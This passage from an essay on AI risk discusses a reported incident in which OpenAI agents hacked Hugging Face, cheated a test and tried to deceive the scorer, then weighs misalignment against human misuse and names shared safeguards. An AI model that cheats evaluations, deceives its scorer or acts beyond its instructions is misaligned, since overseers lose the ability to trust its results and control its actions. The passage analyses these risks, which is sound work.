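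Researchers could help separate the readings by repeating the test in a properly sealed simulation, telling the agents that cheating will score zero and that an honest failure is acceptable. If the agents stopped cheating, the original instruction was probably the main problem. If they kept trying to deceive the scorer, they would be pursuing something the new instructions had ruled out. It would also help to know if OpenAI's training had rewarded similar behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR lists this among the questions a full investigation should answer. METR's own investigators couldn't answer it in six days, and OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

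One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident "a major warning shot". It is a warning about agents, since OpenAI had built these systems to act and they didn't stay within their instructions. The incident isn't an example of a tool becoming an agent by itself, but people are now turning tools into systems of this kind.

### If P4 is false

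If tools become agents that may pursue unintended ends, misalignment adds to the dangers that human controllers already create. A terrorist can still misuse an agent that follows instructions most of the time, and a government can still fear a rival's AI whether or not the rival controls it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe from human-directed AI is 3% and the chance of one from misaligned AI is 2%. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or about 4.9%. They probably aren't independent. Developers in a hurry may neglect both security and alignment, which would raise both risks. But a would-be dictator may not dare to rely on a system that sometimes ignores its orders, so misalignment could make some kinds of misuse less likely.

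The two dangers also need partly different precautions. Protecting a model from theft doesn't remove unintended aims it already has, and training it to follow instructions more reliably doesn't stop its owner from giving a terrible instruction. Some measures help with both, such as logs that an agent can't alter and human approval for irreversible actions. But if a government responded to the Hugging Face attack only by demanding more obedient AI, it could make another accident less likely but the same systems more useful for a coup.
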